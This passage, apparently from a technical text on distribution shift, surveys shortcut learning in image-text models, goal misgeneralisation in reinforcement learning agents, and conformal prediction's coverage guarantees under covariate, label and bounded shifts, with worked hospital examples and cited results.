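Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match images to text, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They used ImageNet, CelebA, in which gender is a shortcut for hair colour, and UrbanCars, in which the background and a nearby object are both shortcuts for the type of car. On CelebA and UrbanCars they measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcuts that a model handles worst. The table gives rank correlations across the models.

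| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Models that are more accurate on familiar data are often more accurate on new data too, but ImageNet accuracy only weakly predicted performance on UrbanCars, with a correlation of 0.27. Two models that scored 83.1% and 83.0% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2%. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones scored 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars on average. But the larger model did better in twelve comparisons and worse in thirteen, so this is stronger evidence that size doesn't help than that it hurts.

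Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but they did not hold the models' architecture fixed in this comparison. When they did hold it fixed in other comparisons, models trained on filtered or larger collections also tended to do better.

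In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 questions about images with a misleading feature, such as skis or ski poles carried by someone who is walking. They tested 15 general-purpose models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the best answered 37.9% correctly, slightly worse than random guessing. The models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions.

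The scores are low partly because Yang and colleagues started from questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. On new synthetic images with the same misleading features, o3 scored 50%, still 35 points below its result on ordinary questions. The benchmark is good evidence that large models use shortcuts, but it doesn't measure how often they do. Of GPT-4o's 11,225 original errors, only 194 passed both an automatic screen and human review as shortcut errors. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) cites recent experiments in which fine-tuned language models generalised well to out-of-distribution data.

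### Why complexity bounds do not help

Learning theorists have proposed many bounds on a network's source error that require no test set. They usually have the form

source error ≤ training error + C,

where C measures the complexity of the network, for example by the size of its weights. If such bounds were tight, they might explain why one network that fits its training data generalises and another doesn't. According to Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, many known bounds are weak or even vacuous.

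Better formulas of this kind provably cannot solve the problem in general. Suppose the class of networks has VC dimension d and the training set contains at most d/2 examples. Any estimate calculated only from the trained network and its training data is off by about 12.5 percentage points or more for at least 49% of the possible combinations of training algorithm and data distribution.

A figure of this size comes from a version of the two-worlds argument with d equally likely inputs, which the networks can label in every possible way. At least half of these inputs are missing from the training set. In one world, the trained network happens to label all the missing inputs correctly, so its error is 0%. In the other, fair coin tosses determine the correct labels of the missing inputs, so its error is about 25% or more. The estimate must again be the same in both worlds, so it is off by about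 12.5 points or more in at least one of them.

A formula may also take account of the training algorithm, since some algorithms may favour networks that generalise. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns certain classes of functions well, no formula can estimate its error accurately on every distribution. Bounds can still be tight for particular algorithms on particular distributions. They also acknowledge disagreement about which published bounds their first theorem covers.

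Hospital A does not need a complexity bound, because its test images already give a tight limit on source error. Even a perfect bound would give A's two networks the same value if their source errors were equal, although their errors at Hospital B are 6% and 14%.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

A reinforcement learning agent learns to choose actions that earn reward, and a shortcut can change what it appears to aim for. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it earns a reward for reaching a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right and going to the coin earned the same reward. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

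Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but earns little reward because it acts as though it had a different goal. An agent that dies or gets stuck has a capability failure instead. Their formal definition compares how probable the agent's behaviour is under a model of agents that pursue some reward and under a model of arbitrary policies. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when reward is low and the first model fits the behaviour better on average.

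How often an agent collects the coin can be misleading, because an agent that ignores the coin may still run into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

More varied training helped agents generalize. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in new levels. More variation was needed in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner and then enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. The agent kept using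 location as a guide until the region was quite large.

In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Seeking yellow things and seeking lines would have earned the same reward in training, so the reward could not have determined which one the agent learned.

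## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and when does the guarantee fail?

Conformal prediction turns the outputs of any trained network into prediction sets with a guaranteed minimum coverage. The guarantee holds whichever features the network has learned to use, as long as the new images and the images used to calibrate the sets are exchangeable. At hospital A, a classifier that relies on ink marks has the same coverage guarantee as one that relies on the shape of the lesion. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Vladimir Vapnik proposed the idea in 1998. The version that suits neural networks best, because it trains the network only once, dates from 2002.

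### Split conformal prediction

Data are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, although they are not independent. If only the last of 1,000 images comes from the new scanner, the images are not exchangeable, because swapping the last image with another would change the joint distribution.

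The method uses a nonconformity score s(x, y), which measures how badly the answer y fits the input x, with higher scores for worse fits. For a classifier, a common choice is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to y. If the network gives "benign" a probability of 0.95, "benign" has a score of 0.05 and "melanoma" has a score of 0.95. For a network that predicts a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, the score can be the absolute difference between y and the prediction.

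Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook, describe split conformal prediction, which uses one part of the labelled data for training and another for calibration. For a coverage of 1 − α with n calibration examples, it works as follows:

1. Train the network on the first part of the data and fix the score.
2. Calculate the score of the correct answer for each of the n calibration examples.
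3. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new input x, return every answer y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every answer. With a 90% target, this happens when there are fewer than nine calibration examples.

Suppose A has 999 labelled images that the network was not trained on, and its staff want 90% coverage. Then k = 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.3, each set contains every answer to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.7.

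The proof uses the rank of the correct answer's score for a new image from A. We don't need to know the correct answer. The set contains it exactly when this score is no larger than the 900th smallest calibration score. If there are no ties, this is the same as the new score being among the 900 smallest of all 1,000 scores. Because the images are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so the probability that the set contains the correct answer is 900/1,000, or 90%.

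In general, the coverage is k/(n + 1), which lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the coverage.

### Accuracy affects the size of the sets

This argument does not depend on the network's accuracy. For example, a network could ignore the image and give "melanoma" a probability drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The scores of the correct answers would then be spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the threshold would be about 0.9 and each answer would enter the set 90% of the time. Coverage would still be 90%, but the average set would contain 1.8 of the two possible answers.

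A's real classifier, with its threshold of 0.3, returns between 0.90 and 0.95 answers on average. The average is below 1 because the set is empty when neither answer reaches a probability of 0.7. The classifier is right 95% of the time, so the procedure can leave some sets empty and still meet a 90% target. A hospital would choose a higher target. For 99%, the threshold would be the 990th smallest score, perhaps 0.8, and an image with probabilities of 60% for "benign" and 40% for "melanoma" would get both answers.

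The choice of score also affects the size of the sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues call it the most important decision in applying the method. In *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (Kasa and Taylor, 2023), a network that identified plants from photographs reached 90% coverage with each of three scores, but the average set contained 1.6, 1.7 or 12.4 species, depending on the score. Higher accuracy usually means smaller sets, but not always. Kasa and Taylor also trained a network to produce small sets. On ImageNet it was 4.5 percentage points less accurate than a conventionally trained network, yet at 99% coverage its sets were slightly smaller, with 29.9 labels against 32.2.

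### How far one calibration set can be off

The 90% coverage is an average over many draws of the calibration set. A's staff have only one calibration set, so the threshold they compute from it may be somewhat too low or too high.

To see by how much, replace each score with the share of all scores at A that are at or below it. If the images are independent and the scores continuous, these shares are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true coverage of a threshold is the share that belongs to it, so the coverage at A is the 900th smallest of 999 such numbers. Han and colleagues use the standard result that this quantity follows a beta distribution, here with parameters 900 and 100. Its mean is 0.9 and its standard deviation is

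√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,001) ≈ 0.0095,

or about one percentage point. Roughly 95% of calibration sets would give a true coverage between 88% and 92%. With 99 images the standard deviation would be 3 points, and with 9,999 it would be 0.3.

If the staff want 95% confidence that their own threshold covers at least 90%, they can use a higher-ranked score as the threshold. They choose the smallest rank k such that a binomial count, with 999 trials and a success probability of 0.9, has at most a 5% chance of reaching k. The threshold is then about the 915th smallest score instead of the 900th, and the average coverage is 91.5%. The 95% confidence has the same meaning here as in the 6.2% limit on A's error rate.

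### Average coverage, coverage per class and coverage per input

The guarantee so far concerns marginal coverage, the average over all of A's images. Doctors may care more about coverage for each class, or for the patient in front of them:

| Kind of coverage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Marginal | P(y in set) ≥ 1 − α |
| Per class | P(y in set \| y = c) ≥ 1 − α for every class c |
| Per input | P(y in set \| x) ≥ 1 − α for every input x |

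Melanomas make up 2% of A's cases. If the sets contained the correct answer for 92% of benign lesions and for no melanomas, marginal coverage would still be 90%.

A separate threshold for each class solves this problem, because the rank argument also works within a class. But A's 999 calibration images would include only about 20 melanomas. With 20, the threshold for "melanoma" would be the 19th smallest score. Coverage would average 19/21, or 90.5%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points across calibration sets. A would need more melanoma images to reduce this variation.

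Kasa and Taylor compared marginal and class coverage on PlantNet-300k, a collection of plant photographs in which 80% of the classes account for just 11% of the images. There was no deliberate shift between the calibration and test images. Across three networks and three scores, marginal coverage was always within 0.2 percentage points of the 90% target, but average class coverage was only 46% to 74%, and between 43% and 74% of the classes fell below the target.

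This last range partly reflects chance, because the rare classes have about four test images each and a single miss brings a class down to 75%. The average over classes does not have this bias, so the failure on rare plants is real.

Guaranteeing coverage for every input is harder still. Suppose a procedure did so for every possible distribution, and inputs vary continuously, so that the same input practically never occurs twice. For almost any input, its set would then have to contain each possible answer, right or wrong, with probability at least 1 − α. With two classes and a 90% target, the set would contain at least 1.8 answers on average, no fewer than with the network that ignored the image. For numerical predictions, the set's expected length would be infinite. Han and colleagues trace this theorem to a 2012 paper by Vovk and to later work by other statisticians.

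The reason is again that two different worlds can produce the same data, although this time there is no shift. Any image has a region of similar images around it so small that the calibration set almost certainly contains none of them. The lesions in that region could all be benign or all be melanomas, and the calibration data would be practically the same. To guarantee 90% coverage in both cases, the prediction set for that image must include "benign" and "melanoma" each about 90% of the time.

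Conformal prediction can achieve approximate coverage for each input under further assumptions. *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) compares two approaches. One changes the score, for example by dividing a forecast's error by the usual error for similar inputs. The other keeps the score and gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new input. The paper shows that the remaining coverage error comes from imperfect estimation of the score, the finite calibration set, and any mismatch between the calibration scores and those typical of the new input. With suitable scores or weights, these errors can shrink as the samples grow, but no finite sample removes them for every distribution.

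### Conformal risk control

Some mistakes are a matter of degree. A network that outlines a lesion may miss a tenth of it or all of it. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and co-authors published in 2024, replaces coverage with an average loss, such as the share of the lesion outside the outline. It needs a setting that makes the output more cautious, here the width of a margin around the outline, and a loss that never increases as the margin widens. If the loss is at most 1, the procedure picks the smallest margin for which

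(total loss on the n calibration examples + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

For exchangeable data, the expected loss on a new example is then at most α. With 999 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the total calibration loss may be at most 99. If the loss is 1 for a missed answer and 0 otherwise, this allows 99 misses, so the threshold is the 900th smallest score. Split conformal prediction uses the same threshold, so it is a special case. The guarantee covers only the average loss, so the network could still miss a few lesions completely.

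### Measured failures under shift

Suppose that hospital B uses A's threshold. The 80% of images that are like A's still have 90% coverage, but the rank argument doesn't apply to images from the new scanner. If the coverage on those images is c, the coverage at B is

72% + 0.2 × c,

which can be anything from 72% to 92%. More calibration images from A would not narrow this range. A more accurate network might do better at B, but its accuracy at A would not restore the guarantee.

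Kasa and Taylor tested conformal prediction under distribution shift on large image classifiers in 2023, and describe their study as the first of its kind with large datasets and models. They set thresholds on half of ImageNet's validation images, then applied them to the other half and to altered or newly collected images. These included images with added noise or blur, drawings and cartoons of the same objects, and photographs chosen because a standard network had misclassified them. They tried three families of networks, several conformal scores and ten random calibration splits. The prediction sets were meant to contain the correct label 90% of the time, but every network fell short of that on every shifted dataset.

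The mildest shift was ImageNet-V2, a test set collected by following the original process as closely as possible. For the conventionally trained network with a 99% target, coverage fell to 97%, so the sets missed the correct label about three times as often as intended. With 10,000 test images, chance would explain a difference of only about 0.1 percentage points. The average set grew from 32 labels to 51, which is a useful sign that the network was less certain, but this growth was not enough to keep coverage at 99%. Coverage also fell to 97% for the network trained to produce small sets. Larger networks generally lost less coverage.

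In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) studied a naturally occurring shift in business transaction data. In each of eight tasks, a model filled in a detail such as the payment terms or the shipping point. Lee trained models on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on data from February to July, and tested them on later data, with a coverage target of 90%. The main models were gradient-boosted trees, which sum the outputs of many small decision trees. Lee trained each of these with 50 random seeds and also tried a small neural network with fewer seeds.

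| Task | Coverage before August 2020, trees | Coverage afterwards, trees | Fall in points, trees | Fall in points, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Delivery terms, whole order | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 | 42.3 |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 | 26.7 |
| Delivery terms, single item | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 | 24.1 |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 | 82.3 |
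| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 | 78.4 |
| Shipping condition | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 | 67.1 |
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 | 60.6 |

All eight tasks spanned the same months, but their coverage losses ranged from almost none to nearly total. Standard tests detected shift in every task, including the one that lost no coverage. When Lee repeated the experiment with the tree models on data from 2018 and 2019, coverage fell by at most 2 points, so the method had worked reasonably well before the pandemic.

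Coverage also varied with the random seed. On the shipping-point task, the trees' average coverage after the shift was 72.7% but the median was 89.9%, because most runs stayed close to the target while some fell far below it.

The sales-group task missed the target even before August. Lee attributes this to the task's 459 classes, but the rank argument holds for any number of classes. The chronological split is a more likely cause. Lee calibrated on the earlier half of the February–July data and evaluated on the later half, and the two halves were not exchangeable if business was already changing during those months.

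On the shipping-condition task, accuracy rose by 11.9 points while coverage fell by 71.6. Lee attributes the worst failures to models relying heavily on one feature, often a document number, and becoming confidently wrong. The score may also have contributed. It adds up the network's probabilities from the most likely answer down to the correct one. If the correct answer is the most likely, with a probability of 0.98, its score is 0.98. A threshold of 0.95 would exclude it, leaving the prediction set empty even though the model's top answer was right. A model that becomes more confident can therefore lose coverage without making more mistakes.

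Lee proposes measuring the share of a model's total feature importance that belongs to its most important feature. A high share is meant to warn of coverage loss, and measuring it requires no data from after the shift. Across the eight tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage for the main trees. For the neural network, the correlation was 0.43, which could easily be due to chance with only eight tasks. On two tasks, the network had no dominant feature and still lost more than 60 points of coverage.

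### Class failures behind a good average

A shift can also leave average coverage intact while coverage fails for one class, as in the move from sketches to photographs described earlier. In the same experiments, Han and colleagues compared a single source threshold for all classes with a separate source threshold for each class. They averaged each class's coverage over ten random splits of the data.

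| Shift | Average coverage, single threshold | Worst class, single threshold | Worst class, separate thresholds | Answers per set, single → separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, new people | 88.1% | 69.9% | 77.2% | 3.9 → 4.7 |
| Human actions, new sensor | 50.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| Small photographs, added noise | 83.8% | 38.7% | 66.9% | 2.6 → 3.6 |
| Clip art to photographs, 65 classes | 98.1% | 19.2% | 86.4% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
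| Sketches to photographs, 345 classes | 97.2% | 45.6% | 61.7% | 4.9 → 13.9 |

When the data shifted from clip art to photographs, average coverage was 8 percentage points above the target, probably because photographs were easier for the network to classify. But for one class, the prediction sets contained the correct label less than a fifth of the time. Someone who checked only average coverage on labelled photographs would have concluded that the sets were larger than necessary.

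Separate thresholds for each class raised the worst class's coverage to 86.4% in that case, but doubled the size of the sets. They made almost no difference for the new sensor, where at least a quarter of the sets were empty with either method. In the shift from sketches to photographs, they improved coverage for the worst class, but average coverage in the weakest tenth of the classes fell from 86.9% to 78.0%. The guarantee for each class holds only if source and target scores are exchangeable within that class, and these shifts evidently broke that condition.

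Weighted and robust variants of the method rely on assumptions about the shift, and online variants use correct answers that arrive after deployment. B could also recalibrate the standard method on a random sample of its own labelled images. The calibration images and new images would then be exchangeable again as long as B's mix of images stayed the same. The network could remain unchanged, and if it did badly on the new scanner's images, the prediction sets would grow to maintain coverage.

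Recalibration for each class can require many labels. In the test with new people, Han and colleagues measured the average coverage of the weakest 6 of the 60 classes. Separate thresholds from the source data gave 79%. Thresholds based on 19 labelled target examples per class gave only 76%, with larger sets, and recalibration did not overtake the source thresholds until it had about 42 examples per class, or some 2,500 labels in all. (Even thresholds based on all the available target labels reached only 84% on this measure, because picking out the six lowest results also picks out bad luck in the test sample.)

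To give 95% confidence that all 60 classes reach 90% coverage at once, the procedure needs at least 74 examples per class. With fewer, at least one threshold is infinite. With 79 examples per class, the average prediction set was 4.4 times as large as with ordinary recalibration, and with 149 it was still more than twice as large.

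## What can be guaranteed if the kind or the size of the shift is known?

Recalibrating the prediction sets at hospital B restores their guarantee but requires labelled images from B. Without those images, B's staff need to know the kind of shift between the two hospitals, such as covariate shift or label shift, or at least a limit on its size. Either can support a guarantee, though neither helps doctors much with images unlike any at A.

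### Weighted conformal prediction

Under covariate shift, A's calibration images have the right labels for B but come in the wrong proportions. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct the proportions with weights. Let w(x) be the density ratio of B to A at the input x. The method changes only how split conformal prediction sets its threshold:

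1. Give each of the n calibration images xᵢ the weight w(xᵢ), and give the new image x the weight w(x).
2. Divide every weight by the total of all n + 1 weights, so that the resulting shares add up to 1.
3. Go through the calibration scores from the lowest upwards, adding up their shares, and stop when the sum reaches 1 − α. The score at that point is the threshold. If the sum never gets that far, the threshold is infinite.

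The proof adapts the rank argument. In a shuffled pile of all n + 1 labelled images, each would be equally likely to be the new one if the images were exchangeable. Under covariate shift, an image's chance of being the new one is proportional to its density ratio. The score of the new image's correct answer is therefore a random draw from the weighted scores, and it falls at or below their 1 − α quantile with probability at least 1 − α. Because we don't know the new image's score, the method treats it as infinite, which never lowers the threshold. The staff need to know the density ratio only up to a constant factor, because that factor cancels out in step 2.

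Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test data using a density ratio they chose, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a 90% coverage target. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of the unshifted test data but only 82.2% of the shifted data. Weighting raised coverage on the shifted data to 90.8%.

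### Effective sample size

Suppose 90% of A's patients are under 70, while B's patients are split evenly between the two age groups. Within each group, images and labels have the same distribution at both hospitals. The density ratio is then 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, for younger patients and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for older ones. If A's ordinary threshold covers 92% of younger patients and 72% of older ones, coverage is 90% at A but 82% at B. The weighted threshold is higher and might cover 96% of younger patients and 84% of older ones, which averages 90% at B.

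Here the staff need to know only the age groups and their shares, not the density of images. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for two hospitals with privacy concerns, in which one hospital withholds a sensitive characteristic of its patients and reports only how common it is.

Weighting makes the threshold less stable, because a few images now carry much of the weight. A common rule of thumb expresses this as an effective sample size:

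n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Of 1,000 calibration images from A, about 900 show younger patients and 100 show older ones. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size, n_eff, is 1,000²/2,778, or 360. With 360 images, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 unweighted images. In the wing-section experiment, Tibshirani and colleagues cut the ordinary method's calibration set to the effective size, and its coverage on unshifted data then varied about as much as the weighted method's.

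Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows that in large samples this rule gives the right variance if the misses are unrelated to the weights. If instead all the misses at B were among older patients, the standard deviation would be 2.1 points, as though A had only 210 images.

Changing how the threshold is set cannot remove the error that comes from a limited effective sample size. Pournaderi proves that for any covariate shift and any rule for setting a single threshold, some distribution of scores makes coverage miss its target by an amount of order √(α(1 − α)/n_eff), with probability at least one quarter. For large samples, the effective size n_eff is n/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (w − 1)² over A's images.

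The paper also gives a formula for staff who want 95% confidence in their own threshold instead of a guarantee averaged over calibration sets. In the two-group example, with 1,000 images, they would have to run the weighted method at 95.4% to be confident of 90% coverage at B. With 10,000 images, 91.6% would be enough. An older method by Park and colleagues keeps each calibration image with probability w(x) divided by the largest ratio, which makes the remaining images an ordinary sample from the target. In this example, it would keep only about 200 of the 1,000 images.

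The largest ratio can be a very pessimistic measure of a shift's difficulty. In one of Pournaderi's examples, a subgroup grows from 0.05% of the source to 1% of the target. The largest ratio is 21, so Park's method would discard 95% of the calibration set. But χ² is only 0.2, and the effective size is 83% of the original, because the shift leaves 99% of the target almost unchanged.

### The version for label shift

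*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) credits Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) with showing that reweighting also works for label shift. The weight of an image now depends on its label. If melanomas make up 2% of cases at A and 10% at B, each melanoma in the calibration set has a weight of 5 and each benign lesion a weight of 0.9/0.98, or 0.92. The new image's label is unknown, so the method tries each label in turn, giving the image a weight of 5 when testing "melanoma" and 0.92 when testing "benign".

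B's staff can estimate the class frequencies without labels. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of melanomas and 5% of benign lesions at A. Under label shift these rates stay the same at B. If the classifier flags 12.5% of B's images, the share of melanomas there is

(12.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 10%.

The calculation relies entirely on the assumption. If a new scanner made benign lesions look suspicious, the extra flags would pass for extra melanomas.

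Under label shift, a method that sets a separate threshold for each class needs no weights. Scores within each class, melanoma or benign, have the same distribution at both hospitals, so hospital A's thresholds keep their coverage for each class however much the class frequencies change.

### No weights for an unseen scanner

Tibshirani and colleagues' guarantee does not cover the new scanner's images because they lie outside the support of A's distribution, so no weighting of A's calibration images can represent them.

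If the staff know that the density ratio is infinite for these images, the new image gets all the weight, so the threshold is infinite and the set is always "melanoma or benign". Images like A's all have the same ratio, 0.8, so their threshold is the ordinary one. Coverage at B is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 100%, or 92%, so the result is valid, but a fifth of the sets are no use to the doctor.

Estimating the ratio can hide the problem. The usual method is to train a second classifier to distinguish A's unlabelled images from B's. If it gives an image a probability p of coming from B, the estimated ratio is p/(1 − p), up to a constant factor. In the wing-section experiment, one such classifier sometimes returned a probability of exactly 1, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped its probabilities at 0.99. With equal numbers of images from both hospitals, that cap would give each new-scanner image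 a ratio of 99 instead of infinity. If the calibration set had 9,999 images, each with a ratio of 0.8, their total weight would be about 8,000, and the new image's share would be only 1.2%. The new image's threshold would then be the 91.1st percentile of A's scores, barely above the ordinary threshold, and its prediction set would look as informative as any other.

### Estimated density ratios

With the estimated ratios, coverage in the wing-section experiment was 91.0%. This was an easy case because there were only five inputs and the shift had exactly the form that one of the two estimators assumed. Ratios are harder to estimate for images, which have thousands of inputs. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) explains that when source and target overlap little, classifiers tend to give a few calibration examples enormous weights, which reduces the effective sample size and makes the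 threshold unstable.

Their alternative, kernel mean matching, chooses weights between 0 and a fixed maximum so that the weighted calibration data and the target data have similar averages for a large family of features. This avoids estimating the ratio directly. A selective version also drops the target examples that are hardest to match.

Laghuvarapu and colleagues tested these methods on five collections of molecules, using neural networks to predict properties such as toxicity. The test molecules were the 15% farthest from the average of each collection. The table gives the average distance between actual and intended coverage, in percentage points, over nine targets from 50% to 90%.

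| Collection | No weights | Classifier weights | Kernel mean matching | Selective version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Tox21 | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| BBB-Martins | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| hERG | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

Classifier weights made coverage worse on the HIV collection. Kernel mean matching gave better coverage than using no weights on every collection, but on BBB-Martins it was still 32 points off the target. The selective version has the best figures in every row, but it gives predictions for only half of the test molecules. Laghuvarapu and colleagues report that it reduced the average error by 55% compared with an earlier weighting method. By their figures, the reduction without selection was 19%.

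They also prove an upper bound on the coverage error, which combines the remaining mismatch between the weighted and target data with a term for the effective sample size. The bound shows why both matter but is too loose to certify a deployment. With an effective sample size of 360 and 95% confidence, the sample-size term alone is 33 percentage points.

Pournaderi's limit on the damage from a wrong ratio is easier to interpret. Weighting A's data by an estimated ratio calibrates the threshold for the target distribution which that ratio implies. The extra miss rate at B is at most the total variation distance between that distribution and the real one. If the staff in the two-group example estimated the share of older patients at 40% when it was really 50%, the distance would be 0.1 and the extra miss rate at most 10 points. The actual loss would usually be much smaller, because an error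 in the weights matters only to the extent that it is related to the scores. If the threshold covered the two groups at rates 12 points apart, the loss would be 1.2 points.

The staff can't calculate this distance from the calibration images and the estimated ratio, because both would be the same whether the real target or the imagined one was correct. The two-worlds argument therefore applies to the weights too.

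Coverage can also hold under covariate shift without weighting. If the prediction sets covered 90% of cases for each input, changing the proportions of the inputs would leave coverage at 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a suitable score brings split conformal prediction close to this ideal for almost all source inputs as the network's probabilities approach the true ones. The result concerns very large samples and does not apply to inputs that never occur in the source.

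### Coverage and total variation distance

Suppose now that B's staff know how large the shift is but not what kind it is. By definition, the probabilities that A's and B's distributions give to any event differ by at most the total variation distance. Applying this to the event that a prediction set contains the correct answer gives

coverage at B ≥ coverage at A − total variation distance.

The distance must cover images and labels jointly, so that it includes any change in the pathologists' criterion. If the relation between image and label for A-like images is the same at B as at A, the distance is 0.2, and 90% coverage at A implies at least 70% at B.

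In the true worst case, coverage at B is 72%. It could fall to 70% only if the shift replaced only images that the sets had covered and kept all those they had missed. Images from B's new scanner instead replace a fifth of each group, so the missed A-like images fall from 10% of all cases to 8%. The same inequality limits the classifier's error rate at B to 5% + 20%, or 25%, while the true worst case is 24%.

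Barber and colleagues give a bound for data that change gradually, so that each calibration example may come from a slightly different distribution. Each example gets a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen without looking at the data, and

loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the whole data sequence before and after swapping example i with the new example. If the examples are independent, dᵢ is at most 2δᵢ − δᵢ², where δᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of these two examples.

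For hospital B this is worse than the direct argument. With δᵢ = 0.2 for every calibration image, dᵢ can be as large as 0.36, which guarantees only 54% coverage. The bound is more useful for gradual drift. Suppose a hospital has one labelled image from each of the last 1,000 days, and the distance from today's distribution grows by 0.001 for each day of age. The staff can let the weights shrink by a constant factor per day:

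| Weight per day of age | Largest possible loss of coverage | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| No reduction | 67 points | 1,000 |
| × 0.99 | 18 points | 199 |
| × 0.95 | 4 points | 39 |

Favouring recent images reduces the possible loss but leaves fewer images to set the threshold. These weights limit the harm from an unknown shift, provided that it is small for recent data, whereas density ratios correct a known shift. If the data are exchangeable, the weights preserve the full guarantee, but Barber and colleagues point out that estimated density ratios do not.

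### Robust prediction sets

B's staff could raise the threshold in advance instead of accepting lower coverage. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) construct prediction sets that keep their coverage for every distribution within a chosen distance, or radius, of the source. They show that the required threshold is a quantile of the source scores at a higher level, which depends only on the radius, the type of distance and the target coverage.

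Their theorem excludes total variation distance, but the inequality above gives the calibration level for that distance. To guarantee 90% coverage within a radius of 0.05, the staff should calibrate at 95%. For a radius of 0.2 they would have to calibrate at 110%, so no finite threshold works. A fifth of the new cases could have arbitrarily high scores, and a 90% target allows only a tenth of cases to be missed, so every set would have to contain both answers. Knowing which images came from the new scanner would let B confine the uninformative sets to those images.

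Cauchois and colleagues' theorem does apply to chi-squared divergence. Suppose a threshold covers a share β of the source. The worst shift in the ball reduces the weight of all covered cases equally and raises the weight of all missed cases equally. If coverage falls from β to z, this reweighting has a divergence of (β − z)²/(β(1 − β)). Solving for z gives the worst-case coverage within a limit of χ²:

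z = β − √(χ² β(1 − β)).

In the two-group example, χ² is 1.78, so the coverage of a threshold that achieves 90% at A could fall to 50%. This would happen if the sets missed every older patient and no younger one. To guarantee 90% throughout the ball, the staff would have to calibrate at 99.5%. The weighted threshold in the example, which covers 96% of younger patients and 84% of older ones, covers only 94.8% of patients at A. The guarantee throughout the ball requires a higher level because it assumes that the staff know the size of the shift but not its direction.

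The guarantee weakens gradually if the assumed radius is too small. With calibration at 99.5% and a true χ² divergence twice the assumed limit, coverage would still be at least 86%, apart from sampling error.

Chi-squared divergence avoids the impossible level of 110% because it excludes inputs that A never sees. The density ratio is infinite for the new scanner's images, so B's distribution of images lies outside every chi-squared ball around A's. However, Cauchois and colleagues require only that the distribution of scores stay within the ball. B could still meet this requirement if the new scanner's images had ordinary scores, but the staff would need labels to check.

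### Distributionally robust optimisation

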